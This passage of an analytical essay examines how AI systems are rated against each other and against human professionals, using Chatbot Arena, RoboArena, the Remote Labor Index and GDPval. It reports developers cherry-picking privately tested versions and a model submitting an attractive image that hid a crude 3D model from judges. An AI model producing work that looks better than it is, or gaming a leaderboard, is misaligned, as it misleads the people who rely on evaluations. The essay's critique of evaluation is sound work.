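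The Arena is closer to chess because competitors can hurt each other, but this also makes the result depend on who else is playing. An agent that undercuts everyone may do well against cautious rivals and go broke against another undercutter, so cycles are possible. In the solo version, each agent faces only the simulator, so final balances can be compared directly, although two runs of the same agent still differ because a language model writes the suppliers' replies. *E-Commerce Bench* was designed to make supplier behaviour reproducible while keeping negotiation. In all these designs, agents win by doing well in a simulated world, and real customers may not behave like simulated ones. The rankings also mostly compare models with each other, so they have no scale based on human performance.

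Bargaining games between models have the same limitation. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists scores for one called PACT, with Claude Fable 5 at 2171 and GPT-5.5 at 2016. The list labels these scores "CMS Points", although they look like Elo ratings. Unless one knows what a 155-point gap predicts about the next bargain, the scores only rank the models.

Real markets have many human participants. Theo Summer, a cofounder of Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Hindustan Times calls this the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. If no bet made money on average, the chance of turning $35 into $1.94 million would be at most 35 in 1.94 million, or about 1 in 55,000, whatever the strategy. If a million people tried, luck alone could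 produce up to about 18 such fortunes on average. Few traders try this, and Summer was already building forecasting systems, so skill seems the likelier explanation. But we heard about him because he won, and he was a person using AI, so his result doesn't show what an AI could do alone.

FutureSearch, another forecasting company, reported a 6% gain since June on a Kalshi portfolio that started at $100,000. Comparing this with Summer's return doesn't show which company trades better, because a small stake can grow in markets too thinly traded for a large one. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an Astral Codex Ten essay, reports a founder's claim that his company was beating the stock market by 25%, and acknowledges that this could be luck. A usable trading contest would fix the starting money, the period and the list of entrants in advance, and include entrants who lost everything in the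 results.

### Robots

*RoboArena* (2025) is the closest thing to a chess circuit for physical work. It compares robot policies, which are programs that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. An evaluator at one of the participating laboratories picks any task and scene, runs two policies without knowing which is which, and records which did better. RoboArena then combines the results of all the pairs into one ranking. *RoboColosseum* (2026) counts 612 such comparisons at seven institutions, and reports that the ranking agreed with exhaustive trials better than the usual method of testing everything at a single site did.

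Chess needs the same rules everywhere, but RoboArena lets kitchens and tasks differ between laboratories, as long as both policies in a pair face the same kitchen and task. Matching conditions only within each pair looks like the most useful idea in any of these contests for rating performance in the open world, because nobody can standardise the world. The method requires restoring the starting conditions before the second competitor begins, which is easy with cups on a table but impossible with a company or an election.

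The result is also slightly less objective than in the other contests because it depends on the evaluator's preference. The winner is usually clear when one robot drops the cup, but when both succeed the evaluator has to judge which did better. All the trials used one type of robot arm, and no people competed. *RoboColosseum* includes a track that ranks policies by paired physical trials and can direct these expensive trials to the pairs whose order is still uncertain.

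### How many contests it takes

None of these contests meets all five of the conditions that chess meets.

| Contest | Fixed rules | Undisputed result | Equal start | Many games | Connected pool with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Yes | Yes | No: computing power and parallel attempts differ | Yes | Yes, though developers usually add the AI afterwards |
| Forecasting | Yes | Yes, after a wait | Same questions, unequal reading speed | Many questions, but they depend on each other | Yes |
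| Simulated business | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, at a computing cost | Mostly AI only |
| Real markets | Yes | Yes | No: stakes differ | Many bets, with shared luck | Yes, but without ratings |
| Robots | Only within a pair | Mostly | Yes, within a pair | Hundreds | AI only |

The column on the number of games deserves a calculation. Suppose one competitor truly wins 55% of its contests against another, with no draws. This is a gap of 35 Elo points, about the size of the standard error after a hundred games, so a hundred contests can't separate this competitor from an equal one. If we accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one, the number needed for a true win rate p is

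n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

| True win rate | Elo gap | Contests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 35 | about 780 |
| 60% | 70 | about 190 |
| 75% | 191 | about 29 |

RoboArena's 612 comparisons cover 21 possible pairings of seven policies, or 29 per pairing on average. That is just enough to recognise a policy that wins three times out of four, although comparisons through shared opponents add some precision. Zheng and colleagues found 79 Codeforces contests in eight months, so a model and a person who entered them all would need more than six years to reach 780 contests. Metaculus Cups run three times a year, so the same number would take 260 years. A contest with 500 people does not count as 500 games for this purpose, because the model performs only once and a poor performance affects its result against everyone.

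Wider contests produce results more slowly, and more results are needed to tell two competitors apart. A year of running a real business tests far more than two hours of programming, but it yields only one result. Luck also plays a larger part, through events such as a rival's collapse or a change in the law, and it pulls the better competitor's win rate towards 50%. When that win rate falls from 60% to 55%, the number of contests needed quadruples. If the better of two managers comes out ahead in 55% of years, it would take almost eight years to show this with a hundred matched pairs of businesses running at once.

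Twenty-nine pairs could be enough to show, in a single year, that a competitor wins 75% of the time. Ratings based on broad real-world contests would therefore be coarse. They could show that an AI system is far better than human managers, but not that it is slightly better.

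## Judging open-ended work in pairs

Most real work doesn't come with a score, so someone has to judge it. Marks out of ten are a poor way to do this, because two readers can agree about the quality of a piece and still give it different marks. Choosing the better of two pieces is easier, and it produces a win, a loss or a tie, which is enough to calculate a rating. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used pairs in *Chatbot Arena* because they could not hold their judges, tens of thousands of strangers, to a single marking scheme.

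### From two pieces of work to a result

The organiser gives both competitors the same task, with the same files and instructions. The tasks can differ from one pair to the next, as in RoboArena.

The organiser then hides who made what, though this rarely works completely. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals to compare AI and human work from their own occupations, and removed the models' names from the files. They warn that the professionals may still have recognised some models by their style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Rewriting the text would have hidden these clues, but it would also have changed the work being judged.

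With many competitors, someone has to choose which pairs to compare. A match between a very strong system and a very weak one provides little information, because the likely result is already known. Chiang and colleagues proposed picking the pair for which one more vote would most reduce the uncertainty. In their simulation, this rule needed 4,400 votes to estimate the win rates between models to a set precision, while random pairing needed 6,800. The rule helped less with estimating the ratings themselves, which took 16,400 votes instead of 17,200.

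The judge then records a win, a tie or a loss, which can depend on the exact question asked. In *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of real freelance projects, evaluators decide which of two AI deliverables is closer to something a reasonable client would accept, and which has the higher overall quality. The first answer determines the result unless both deliverables are acceptable, in which case the second does. An attractive animation that ignores the brief therefore loses to a plain one that follows it. Three people judge each pair, and the majority verdict stands. If all three disagree, the pair counts as a tie.

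A judge can only assess what is visible at the time, which seriously limits a rating of real-world performance. Someone comparing two business plans, for example, can't see how either business would turn out, and the more persuasive plan could be the one that fails. The Remote Labor Index leaves out jobs such as search-engine optimisation because their value takes time to show.

### Fitting ratings to the verdicts

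The last step turns the verdicts into ratings, usually with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each system a positive number, its strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

chance that A beats B = a / (a + b)

A system's rating is 400 × log10(strength), plus a constant that the anchor fixes. Substituting this into the formula gives Elo's curve, so a gap of 400 points still means odds of 10 to 1, but the method of estimating the ratings is different.

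Suppose three systems, A, B and C, each meet on 30 tasks, and a tie counts as half a win for both sides.

| Pair | Wins for the first | Ties | Wins for the second | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 20 | 4 | 6 | 22–8 |
| A against C | 20 | 4 | 6 | 22–8 |
| B against C | 20 | 4 | 6 | 22–8 |

Over 60 comparisons each, A scored 44, B scored 30 and C scored 16. The fit looks for the strengths that make these results most probable. In this model, they are the strengths at which every system's expected total equals its actual total. One can reach them by starting with a strength of 1 for everyone and repeatedly applying the rule

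new strength = actual score / sum over opponents of [comparisons / (own strength + opponent's strength)]

In the first round, A gets 44 / (30/2 + 30/2), or 1.47, B gets 1 and C gets 0.53. Only the ratios matter, here 2.75 to 1.88 to 1. The second round gives 3.50 to 2.04 to 1, the third gives 3.76 to 2.03 to 1, and the ratios settle at 4 to 2 to 1. At those strengths, A should score 20 of 30 against B and 24 of 30 against C, which adds up to its actual total of 44. The totals for B and C match too. If we anchor C at 1000, B's rating is 1000 + 400 × log10(2), or 1120, and A's is 1241.

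The fitted ratings match the totals exactly, but not the individual pairings. They predict a score of 24–6 for A against C, and the actual score was 22–8. A did no better against the weakest system than against the middle one, and one rating per system cannot represent that. With 30 comparisons per pair, chance easily explains a difference of two wins.

Elo updates ratings after every game, so the final ratings depend on the order of the results. Suppose two models start level, with K at 20. If the first wins five comparisons and then loses five, it ends about 23 points behind. If it loses five and then wins five, it ends about 23 points ahead. Giving recent games more weight makes sense for chess players, because those games are better evidence of their current form. But a fixed version of an AI model doesn't change, so an early win is as informative as a late one, and the Bradley–Terry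 fit rates these two models equal in either order. Chatbot Arena first published Elo scores, then switched to Bradley–Terry scores because, according to Chiang and colleagues, they are better for statistical estimation. They also come with confidence intervals.

Fitting the ratings requires chains of comparisons that link all the systems, as in chess, and an unbiased selection of results. Pairs that the organiser shows more often would otherwise dominate the ratings, so Chiang and colleagues divide each vote's weight by the probability of showing that pair.

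### Allowing for unreliable judges

Bradley–Terry takes every verdict at face value. If judges sometimes pick the worse piece of work by mistake, the stronger system wins less often than it should, and the fitted gap comes out too small. A variant called Crowd-BT adds a number for the judge's reliability. In its usual form, with p as the Bradley–Terry chance that A's work is better and q as the chance that the judge reports this correctly,

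chance that the judge picks A = q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p)

If A is truly 241 points ahead, its work is better in 80% of comparisons (p = 0.8). A judge who identifies the better work 90% of the time (q = 0.9) picks A in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%, of comparisons. Under plain Bradley–Terry, 74% corresponds to a gap of only 182 points. The underestimate is much worse for large gaps because this judge never picks one side more than 90% of the time. A true gap of 800 points is estimated at about 367.

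We can't estimate q, the judge's reliability, from one pair of systems, since a 74% win rate could equally come from a perfect judge and a gap of 182 points. Estimating it takes many systems, because the gap between the first and third must equal the gap between the first and second plus the gap between the second and third. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses Crowd-BT in version 1.1 of AA-Briefcase, its benchmark of office work. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company estimates reliability from past verdicts, separately for each kind of check. The change from the previous version moved the ratings but largely preserved the order of the models, as one would expect if it mostly stretched a compressed scale.

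AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks in four simulated projects that run over several weeks, with thousands of input files. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, AI models judge each deliverable using a pass-or-fail checklist and two pairwise comparisons, one for the quality of the analysis and one for presentation. One of three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, decides each comparison, which limits the advantage any company's models could get from a judge of their own family. Artificial Analysis turns the checklist scores into imaginary head-to-head matches so it can combine all three parts into one rating.

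In early December 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led at 1811, with an interval of about 10 points either way, and Claude Opus 5.5 followed at 1796. The scale is anchored by fixing GPT-5.5 at medium effort to 1000. No human worker appears on the leaderboard, so a score of 1811 could be far above the professional standard or below it.

Ninety-one comparisons between two equal systems leave a standard error of about 36 points on the gap between their ratings, so a model can reach an interval of 10 points only by being compared with many opponents on the same 91 tasks. As in a large programming contest, those results are not independent, and intervals calculated as if they were independent are too narrow.

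A more basic weakness of the reliability term is that it models only random mistakes. If every judge prefers the longer memo, their verdicts will agree, and their estimated reliability will be high.

### What the voters of Chatbot Arena reward

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is the largest experiment in rating AI models by pairwise judgement. Researchers at Berkeley and other universities opened the site in April 2023. The paper *Chatbot Arena* reported about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people by January 2024. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* later reported over 3 million votes on more than 400 public models.

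A visitor to the site types any request and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of rising standards among the voters, lists the four voting options: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Rising standards would make scores out of ten hard to compare over time, but they affect pairwise votes less because a stricter voter is stricter with both answers.

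Chiang and colleagues checked the votes by asking graduate students to judge a sample of the same answers blind, with time to look up facts. The students agreed with the public in 73% to 83% of cases, and with each other in 79% to 90%. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to voters who overlooked factual errors. Mistakes like this shrink the rating gap between stronger and weaker models. The public preferred GPT-4 Turbo to the much weaker Llama 2 13B in 81% of the sampled comparisons, while the two students who judged them preferred it in 89% and 87%. In Elo points, that is a gap of about 254 for the public, but 370 and 329 for the students.

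The ratings also depend on what visitors ask. In one test, GPT-4 beat Llama 2 70B on 97% of requests to program a game in Python but on only 53% of requests for film recommendations. Those win rates correspond to rating gaps of roughly 585 and 23 points, although each is based on just 30 requests judged by a model. The overall rating averages over whatever people type, and Chiang and colleagues expected those people to be mainly hobbyists and researchers.

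Critics say that the voters reward style. Surge AI, which sells human-made training data and so has an interest in the matter, claims that visitors skim for a couple of seconds and that long answers with bold headings raise a model's ranking. It bases this on its experience with the data, not on a controlled study. In the best-known case, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in 2025 that was customised for human preference. The leaderboard's operators said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, in a statement reproduced on Willison's blog (2025), and then added the version that Meta had released to the public. A high rating for the customised version measured what voters liked, but anyone who took it to describe the released model was misled.

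### Testing in private and publishing the best

In April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues published a broader criticism, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, based on 2 million of the site's comparisons, covering 243 models. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site. The paper found that some developers tested many unreleased versions of a model under false names and published a score only for the one they chose to release. Meta had 27 such versions on the site in the run-up to Llama 4.

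This breaks the requirement that the results be an unbiased selection. A measured rating is the true rating plus luck, and the highest of several measured ratings tends to include good luck. To show this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model on the real site. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had an interval of roughly 21 points either way, which means a standard error of about 11. The best of 27 identical copies would on average score two standard errors too high, or about 20 points, through luck alone.

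Arena's operators correctly replied that the intervals of the two copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. This doesn't answer the objection, because a developer with many entries can exploit that noise. The operators' better argument is that the advantage shrinks as a published model collects more votes. They calculate that it is about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and approaches zero after that. They also objected that the much larger gains in the paper came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread between versions. The paper is inconsistent about the size of these gains, giving about 100 points for ten versions in its summary and about 50 points for twenty in the body.

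Luck explains only part of the gain from testing several versions and picking the best. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059. If such a difference is real, it will remain after new votes come in. Arena's operators think the benchmark is working as intended when it helps developers find their best model. That seems fair if "best" means the model that Arena's visitors prefer. But picking the most popular of 27 versions widens the gap between a model's rating and its general ability, which matters to anyone who reads one as the other. Willison complained that the operators' first public response skipped over this cherry-picking.

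The developers with the most entries also received the most data. By the paper's count, Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of it, and could learn from it what visitors ask. In an experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. The operators replied that ArenaHard uses a model judge instead of human votes, so the result might not carry over to the site. They also said open models had received 40.9% of the comparisons, not under 9% as the paper reported. The two sides hardly differ on this, because the paper's figure counts only fully open-source models. Adding its share for models with downloadable weights brings the total to 38.6%.

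The operators have since changed some of the rules. Under the April 2026 policy, set out in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a score based on votes from before a model's release counts as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, which corrects for luck. A public list now records every model withdrawn from comparisons. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 models had been withdrawn but only 47 were on the official list. Developers may still test several versions privately and withdraw one before its score is final. The operators have not adopted Singh and colleagues' first recommendation, which was to publish every result permanently.

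A rating for real-world performance would face stronger pressure of this kind because more money would depend on it. Chess avoids the problem because a player can't enter a tournament under many names and keep only the best result.

### How often people agree

Visitors to Arena judge short answers in seconds or minutes. Larger work takes longer to judge and leaves more room for disagreement. In the Remote Labor Index, evaluators spent 17 minutes on average comparing two AI deliverables. Two evaluators gave the same verdict (first better, second better or tie) 56.9% of the time, compared with about 33% if they had chosen at random. They gave directly opposed verdicts 5.9% of the time. In the remaining 37%, one saw a tie and the other saw a winner. Evaluators rarely disagree about which deliverable is better, but they often disagree about whether the difference is large enough to count. Their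 verdicts can support a rating, though it takes more verdicts than a chess rating takes game results.

The same evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether an AI deliverable was at least as good as the professional's. This figure is much higher but is weaker evidence, because the best AI system at the time passed on only 2.5% of projects. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree 94% of the time, since they would nearly always both reject the work. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as AI work becomes more complex.

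Patwardhan and colleagues measured agreement differently for GDPval, counting identical verdicts as 1, a tie against a win as 0.5, and opposed verdicts as 0. By this measure, agreement between experts averaged 70.8%. The Remote Labor Index figures convert to 75.5% (56.9 plus half of 37.2), so the two groups of human judges were about equally consistent, even though the raw percentages look far apart.

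Patwardhan and colleagues also built an automated grader from OpenAI's GPT-5 model. It agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another about 71% of the time. Choosing among the three verdicts at random would score about 56% on this measure, so the grader beat chance by about 10 points, roughly a third less than the experts' 15. The grader did worst on the stronger OpenAI models, and the researchers connect this to earlier evidence that models favour their own output. It also could not handle 12 of the 220 tasks, for reasons such as needing the internet or programming languages other than Python.

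### A model judge against human judges

A model judge is attractive because it costs less than expert judges. Each expert comparison in GDPval took over an hour. Distinguishing two systems 35 Elo points apart takes about 780 comparisons, which would require about 780 hours of professional time even with only one expert per comparison.

In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety, which develops the Remote Labor Index with Scale AI, published a test of whether a model could replace the human judges. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a judge built from a frontier model. The judge opens both deliverables in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers calibrated it on four earlier AI systems, whose work people had accepted 3.3% of the time overall, by adjusting a single threshold until the judge accepted about the same share.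 They then applied it to two newer models it had not seen.

The last two columns of this table convert each acceptance rate into a number of Elo points below the professional, counting every accepted project as a win.

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the model judge | Points below the professional, by people | Points below, by the model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 470 | 265 |
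| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 417 | 254 |

The judge accepted two to three times as much work as people did, which moved both models 160 to 210 points closer to human level. It still ranked the AI systems in nearly the same order as people did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90 (1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated). This result is encouraging but imprecise, because it is based on only a handful of systems.

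The Center for AI Safety attributes the error to the difficulty of judging the work. Checking an architect's 3D model requires opening it in the right program and inspecting the geometry, and AI systems are still weak at operating such software. On one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, while its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge that can't reliably use the software would miss flaws that a client would notice on opening the model. This also explains why calibration failed. The researchers had set the threshold on older systems, and newer systems produce work that looks better without a matching improvement in quality.

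A Crowd-BT term would not correct this, because the mistakes all favour the AI. The error also distorts comparisons between AI systems. The two new models were 117 and 170 points ahead of the earlier group by the human verdicts, but more than 300 points ahead by the model judge's. The judge also understated the gap between the two new models, at 10 points instead of 54. The Center for AI Safety concludes that such a judge is useful for tracking relative progress. These numbers support that conclusion for the order of the systems, but not for the size of the gaps between them.

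Even the ranking order is reliable only while the systems' hidden faults are similar. A developer who trained a model to produce convincing fakes would move it up the ranking. Researchers are working on better methods. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes one for mathematics too hard for people to check in full, in which an answer stands unless someone can point to a specific, checkable mistake. This method is better suited to proofs than to work on bathrooms, where quality depends largely on what the client will accept.

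For now, model judges can make the many comparisons needed to rank AI systems. Measuring how far a system is from human level requires people to compare its work with a professional's.

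## Putting human workers on the same scale

Chess engines get their ratings almost entirely by playing other engines, so their rating lists are not directly comparable with FIDE's list of human players. Stockfish 8's rating of 3,400 is 550 points above Garry Kasparov's 2,850, but that gap is not a reliable measure of how much stronger Stockfish is. No games establish how far one list should shift to line up with the other, and 100 points between two engines may not mean the same as 100 points between two grandmasters. To estimate when a home computer could first have matched Kasparov, hippke has to assume that the lists line up.

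Leaderboards of AI systems have the same limitation. To put people on such a scale, someone has to compare their work directly with the work of the systems on it, and do so often enough. How often depends on how evenly matched the two sides are. If one side wins a share p of n comparisons, the standard error of the measured gap is about

174 / √(n × p × (1 − p)) Elo points

Estimating a rating gap with a standard error of 35 points takes a hundred comparisons when the sides are evenly matched, but about a thousand when one side wins 97.5% of the time, because the size of the gap then has to be estimated from rare upsets. The best AI systems for linking humans to the scale are therefore those that people sometimes beat and sometimes lose to.

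### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index makes this direct comparison on every project. To build it, Mazeika and colleagues bought 550 finished projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, paying an average of $41 for each. They added some from other sources, and 240 projects remained after screening. Each consists of the brief, the input files and the professional's finished work.

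The projects include video, architecture, product design, game development and data analysis. In one, a client wants an engagement ring redrawn as a 3D model with a differently cut stone, along with realistic pictures in two colours of gold. The professionals reported spending an average of 28.9 hours on a project, with a median of 11.5. The average price was $632.60 and the median was $200.

An evaluator studies the brief and the professional's work, then gives the AI's work one of three grades. The lowest grade means a reasonable client would not accept the work. The middle grade means it meets the brief as well as the professional's work does. The highest grade means it is also better overall than the professional's work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work receives one of the top two grades. The professional's work has a fixed rating of 1,000.

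In October 2025 the best agent, a general-purpose commercial system called Manus, succeeded on six projects, an automation rate of 2.5%. Most failures fell far short. Across all the agents, about 18% of deliverables had corrupt or unusable files, 36% were incomplete and 46% were of poor quality, and some had more than one of these problems. Failures included an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

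The evaluators knew which work was the professional's, which could have biased them against the AI. To check, two of the researchers regraded a random sample of 50 comparisons and found no case where an evaluator had wrongly rejected the AI's work. But a sample of 50 only shows that such mistakes probably affect less than 5.8% of cases. If the true figure were that high, Manus's automation rate would have been about 8%.

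By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had raised the best rate to 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety. The previous best was 4.17%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Fable 5 also heads the public leaderboard, Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

The increase from 2.5% to 15.8% is a fair measure of what people can now get from AI, but better models are only part of the reason for it. In the original tests, an agent's work on a project cost $2.34 on average and never more than $30. In the July tests, the budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because its output costs more. The Center for AI Safety also gave agents up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a powerful graphics processor where a project needed one. A second AI agent acted as a demanding client and sent work back for revision.

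### Two ratings for the same agent

An automation rate converts directly into a rating if we count every accepted project as a win. With a as the automation rate,

rating = 1000 + 400 × log10(a / (1 − a))

For Fable 5, a is 0.158, so the ratio is 0.188, its logarithm is −0.727 and the rating is 709. Chance alone leaves a range of roughly 650 to 770. For Manus, a is 0.025 and the rating is 364. But Mazeika and colleagues published a rating of 509 for Manus, which implies that it would match or beat the professional on 5.6% of projects, more than twice the actual 2.5%.

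The other agents show the same discrepancy.

| Agent | Projects accepted, of 240 | Rating from the automation rate | Published rating | Acceptance rate implied by the published rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | 364 | 509 | 5.6% |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 331 | 468 | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 331 | 441 | 3.9% |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 292 | 436 | 3.7% |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | 241 | 454 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 170 | 411 | 3.3% |

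Mazeika and colleagues call the two measures fully compatible because the automation rate is the chance of a win or tie against the professional, but the published numbers don't support this claim.

Chance is a poor explanation for this, because the grades behind the automation rates also went into the published ratings, and all six agents come out too high. Manus's implied rating is still very uncertain, since six successes in 240 are consistent with a true rate between about 1.2% and 5.3%.

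Ties make the discrepancy worse, because the automation rate counts work that only equals the professional's as a full success, while the ratings count a tie as half a win. If all six of Manus's successes were ties, it would score 1.25% against the professionals and have a rating of 241.

The ratings also draw on comparisons between agents, with a median of 25 projects for each pair. These comparisons could move an individual agent away from the rating implied by its automation rate. For example, Manus might beat the other agents more convincingly than its six successes would suggest. But the comparisons can't raise every agent's rating at once, because in a plain Bradley–Terry fit the professionals' expected total has to equal their actual total. If some agents' ratings are too high against the professionals, others must be too low, but none of them is too low. On the published ratings,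 these six agents should have succeeded on 4.2% of projects on average, but they succeeded on 1.7%.

So something beyond the plain fit probably narrowed the gap. Many fitting programs pull extreme ratings towards the middle to keep them finite. Even a weak pull could matter here, because the researchers averaged all the verdicts on each pair into a single preference before fitting, which left few data points to offset it.

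The two measures may instead have used different verdicts. The researchers rechecked every project on which evaluators had accepted an AI's work, to remove mistaken acceptances. If the ratings used the verdicts from before this recheck, they would count some of the agents' failures as successes. But this would explain the whole discrepancy only if more than half of the original acceptances were mistakes, which seems like a lot for trained evaluators voting in threes.

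Whatever the cause, the automation rate better measures the gap between an agent and a professional because it compares them directly. The published ratings are still useful for ranking the agents, which is hard to do from automation rates when agents differ by only one or two accepted projects.

### GDPval and its AI-judged version

GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, also compares AI work with professional work, but on different tasks. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy, such as finance, government and health care. Among the occupations in each sector whose work is mostly digital, OpenAI chose the highest-earning ones. The products are typically documents, spreadsheets and presentations, and a task takes a professional seven hours on average.

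According to Epoch AI, an expert ranks the model's deliverable and the professional's without being told which is which. This is closer to a chess game than the Remote Labor Index's method is, since the index grades work against a known human reference.

According to systems-analysis.ru's wiki article *GDPval-AA v2*, experts in the early results rated Claude Opus 4.1 as good as or better than the professional on 47 to 48% of the 220 public tasks. The figure for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, was about 12%. If ties count as wins, Opus 4.1 was about 15 to 20 Elo points below the professional and GPT-4o about 350 below. Counting ties this way slightly overstates the AI's rating. Two equally good workers who tie on 10% of tasks would each win or tie on 55% of them, so 50% is slightly below parity.

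Artificial Analysis runs the 220 public tasks in its own test, GDPval-AA, which uses AI judges and mostly compares models with each other. In early June 2026, it rated Claude Opus 4.8 at 1890 and GPT-5.5 at 1769. Later that month it released version 2 and moved the scale so that human performance stood at 1,000 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Opus 4.8 was now at 1638 and GPT-5.5 at 1531, while Claude Fable 5 led at 1818. Opus 4.8's rating had fallen by 252 points, although the model hadn't changed. Version 2 also changed the judges and the number of steps allowed, but most of the drop must come from the shift in scale, since GPT-5.5 fell by a similar 238 points.

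On this scale, Fable 5 was 818 points above the professionals, so the judges should prefer its work 99.1% of the time. According to Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies AI, objected that AI models were judging other models on public questions, and that it was unclear how anyone had established the human rating. Gentic.news reports that he had earlier said the first version "tells us nothing" because a single Google model did the judging. Version 2 replaced that model with a panel of three, which helps if the problem is one judge's taste, but not if AI judges share preferences that professionals lack.

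His objection about the human rating is more serious for this purpose. Suppose the judges had compared Fable 5 with a professional on all 220 tasks and the predicted 99.1% win rate was right. The professionals would have won about two comparisons, and the gap would have a standard error of about 125 points. If judges picked the worse deliverable 5% of the time, direct comparisons couldn't show a gap of more than about 510 points, however good the model was. A gap of 818 points therefore requires either judges who almost never choose the professional's work over the model's, or a chain of comparisons in which one model beats the professionals, another beats that model, and so on. The gaps in a chain can be added only if the judges reward the same qualities at every link.

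OpenAI's expert verdicts allow a rough check. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both dropped by about 245 points when Artificial Analysis moved the scale, so professionals would have been near 1,245 on the old one. systems-analysis.ru lists GPT-4o at 348 on the old scale, about 900 points lower. With that gap, GPT-4o's work should equal or beat a professional's less than 1% of the time, but OpenAI's experts judged that it did so about 12% of the time. Perhaps GPT-4o handled Artificial Analysis' tools badly, and a shift estimated from two strong models may not hold for a weak one. Still, the AI-judged scale seems to place competitors much further apart than the experts did. If it also does this above the human level, the 818-point figure is too high.

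Later in 2026, version 2.1 removed humans from the definition of the scale. Artificial Analysis now fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at maximum effort, at 1600 and measures all other ratings relative to it. Each comparison is between work by two different models, and human professionals receive no rating under the scoring rules. Artificial Analysis has also dropped GDPval-AA from its main index of AI capability, where version 2 had carried the largest weight.

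In late November, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first at 1866, plus or minus 26 points. That was 266 points above the DeepSeek model, so Opus 5.5's work should be better on about 82% of tasks. A score of 1866 no longer means 866 points above human professionals, as it would have under the June announcement. Subtracting a constant doesn't recover the human rating either, because version 2.1 uses the Crowd-BT model, which stretches large gaps more than small ones.

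### A thousand points apart

Three models have ratings against professionals on both the Remote Labor Index and the human-anchored version of GDPval-AA. The Remote Labor Index figures in this table come from automation rates.

| Model | Remote Labor Index | GDPval-AA version 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 291 below | 818 above | 1,109 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 417 below | 638 above | 1,055 |
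| GPT-5.5 | 470 below | 531 above | 1,001 |

The two tests put the models in the same order, but they disagree by about a thousand points on where the human professional belongs.

The AI judges probably explain some of the difference, since the Center for AI Safety's model judge overrated Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 by 160 to 210 points relative to professionals. But the results also differed widely when people judged both tests. In autumn 2025, experts placed Claude Opus 4.1 within 20 points of the professionals on GDPval, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, a slightly newer model from the same company, was about 670 points below them on the Remote Labor Index. The comparison is loose because the models and their tools were different. Even so, perhaps 600 of the thousand points seem to come from differences in the work and in what counts as success.

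The work differs because each group of researchers chose it for their own purposes. GDPval's documents and spreadsheets suit language models. The Remote Labor Index contains a lot of design, video and 3D modelling, where an AI has to look at or listen to what it has made to check it. Mazeika and colleagues started from Upwork's 64 categories of work and ended with 23. They left out content writing because AI could already do many of the projects, so they would have been uninformative. This is sensible for a test of what AI still can't do, but it lowers the AI's rating against humans. They also left out work that requires talking to clients or working in a team, where current agents might well do worse.

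If 240 writing projects were added to the index and Fable 5 matched the professional on 80% of them, its automation rate would rise from 15.8% to about 48%, and its rating from 709 to 985, even though neither the model nor the professionals had changed. A rating against humans therefore depends on the mix of work used to measure it, and a real-world rating would need a mix that represents real-world work.

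It also matters whether work has to satisfy a client or only beat another attempt. A client may reject a good-looking floor plan because one wall is in the wrong place. When an expert picks the better of two reports, the same kind of mistake matters less if the other report has faults too. According to the Center for AI Safety, Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were still unprofessional. A client would reject that ring even though a judge would prefer it to a weaker agent's.

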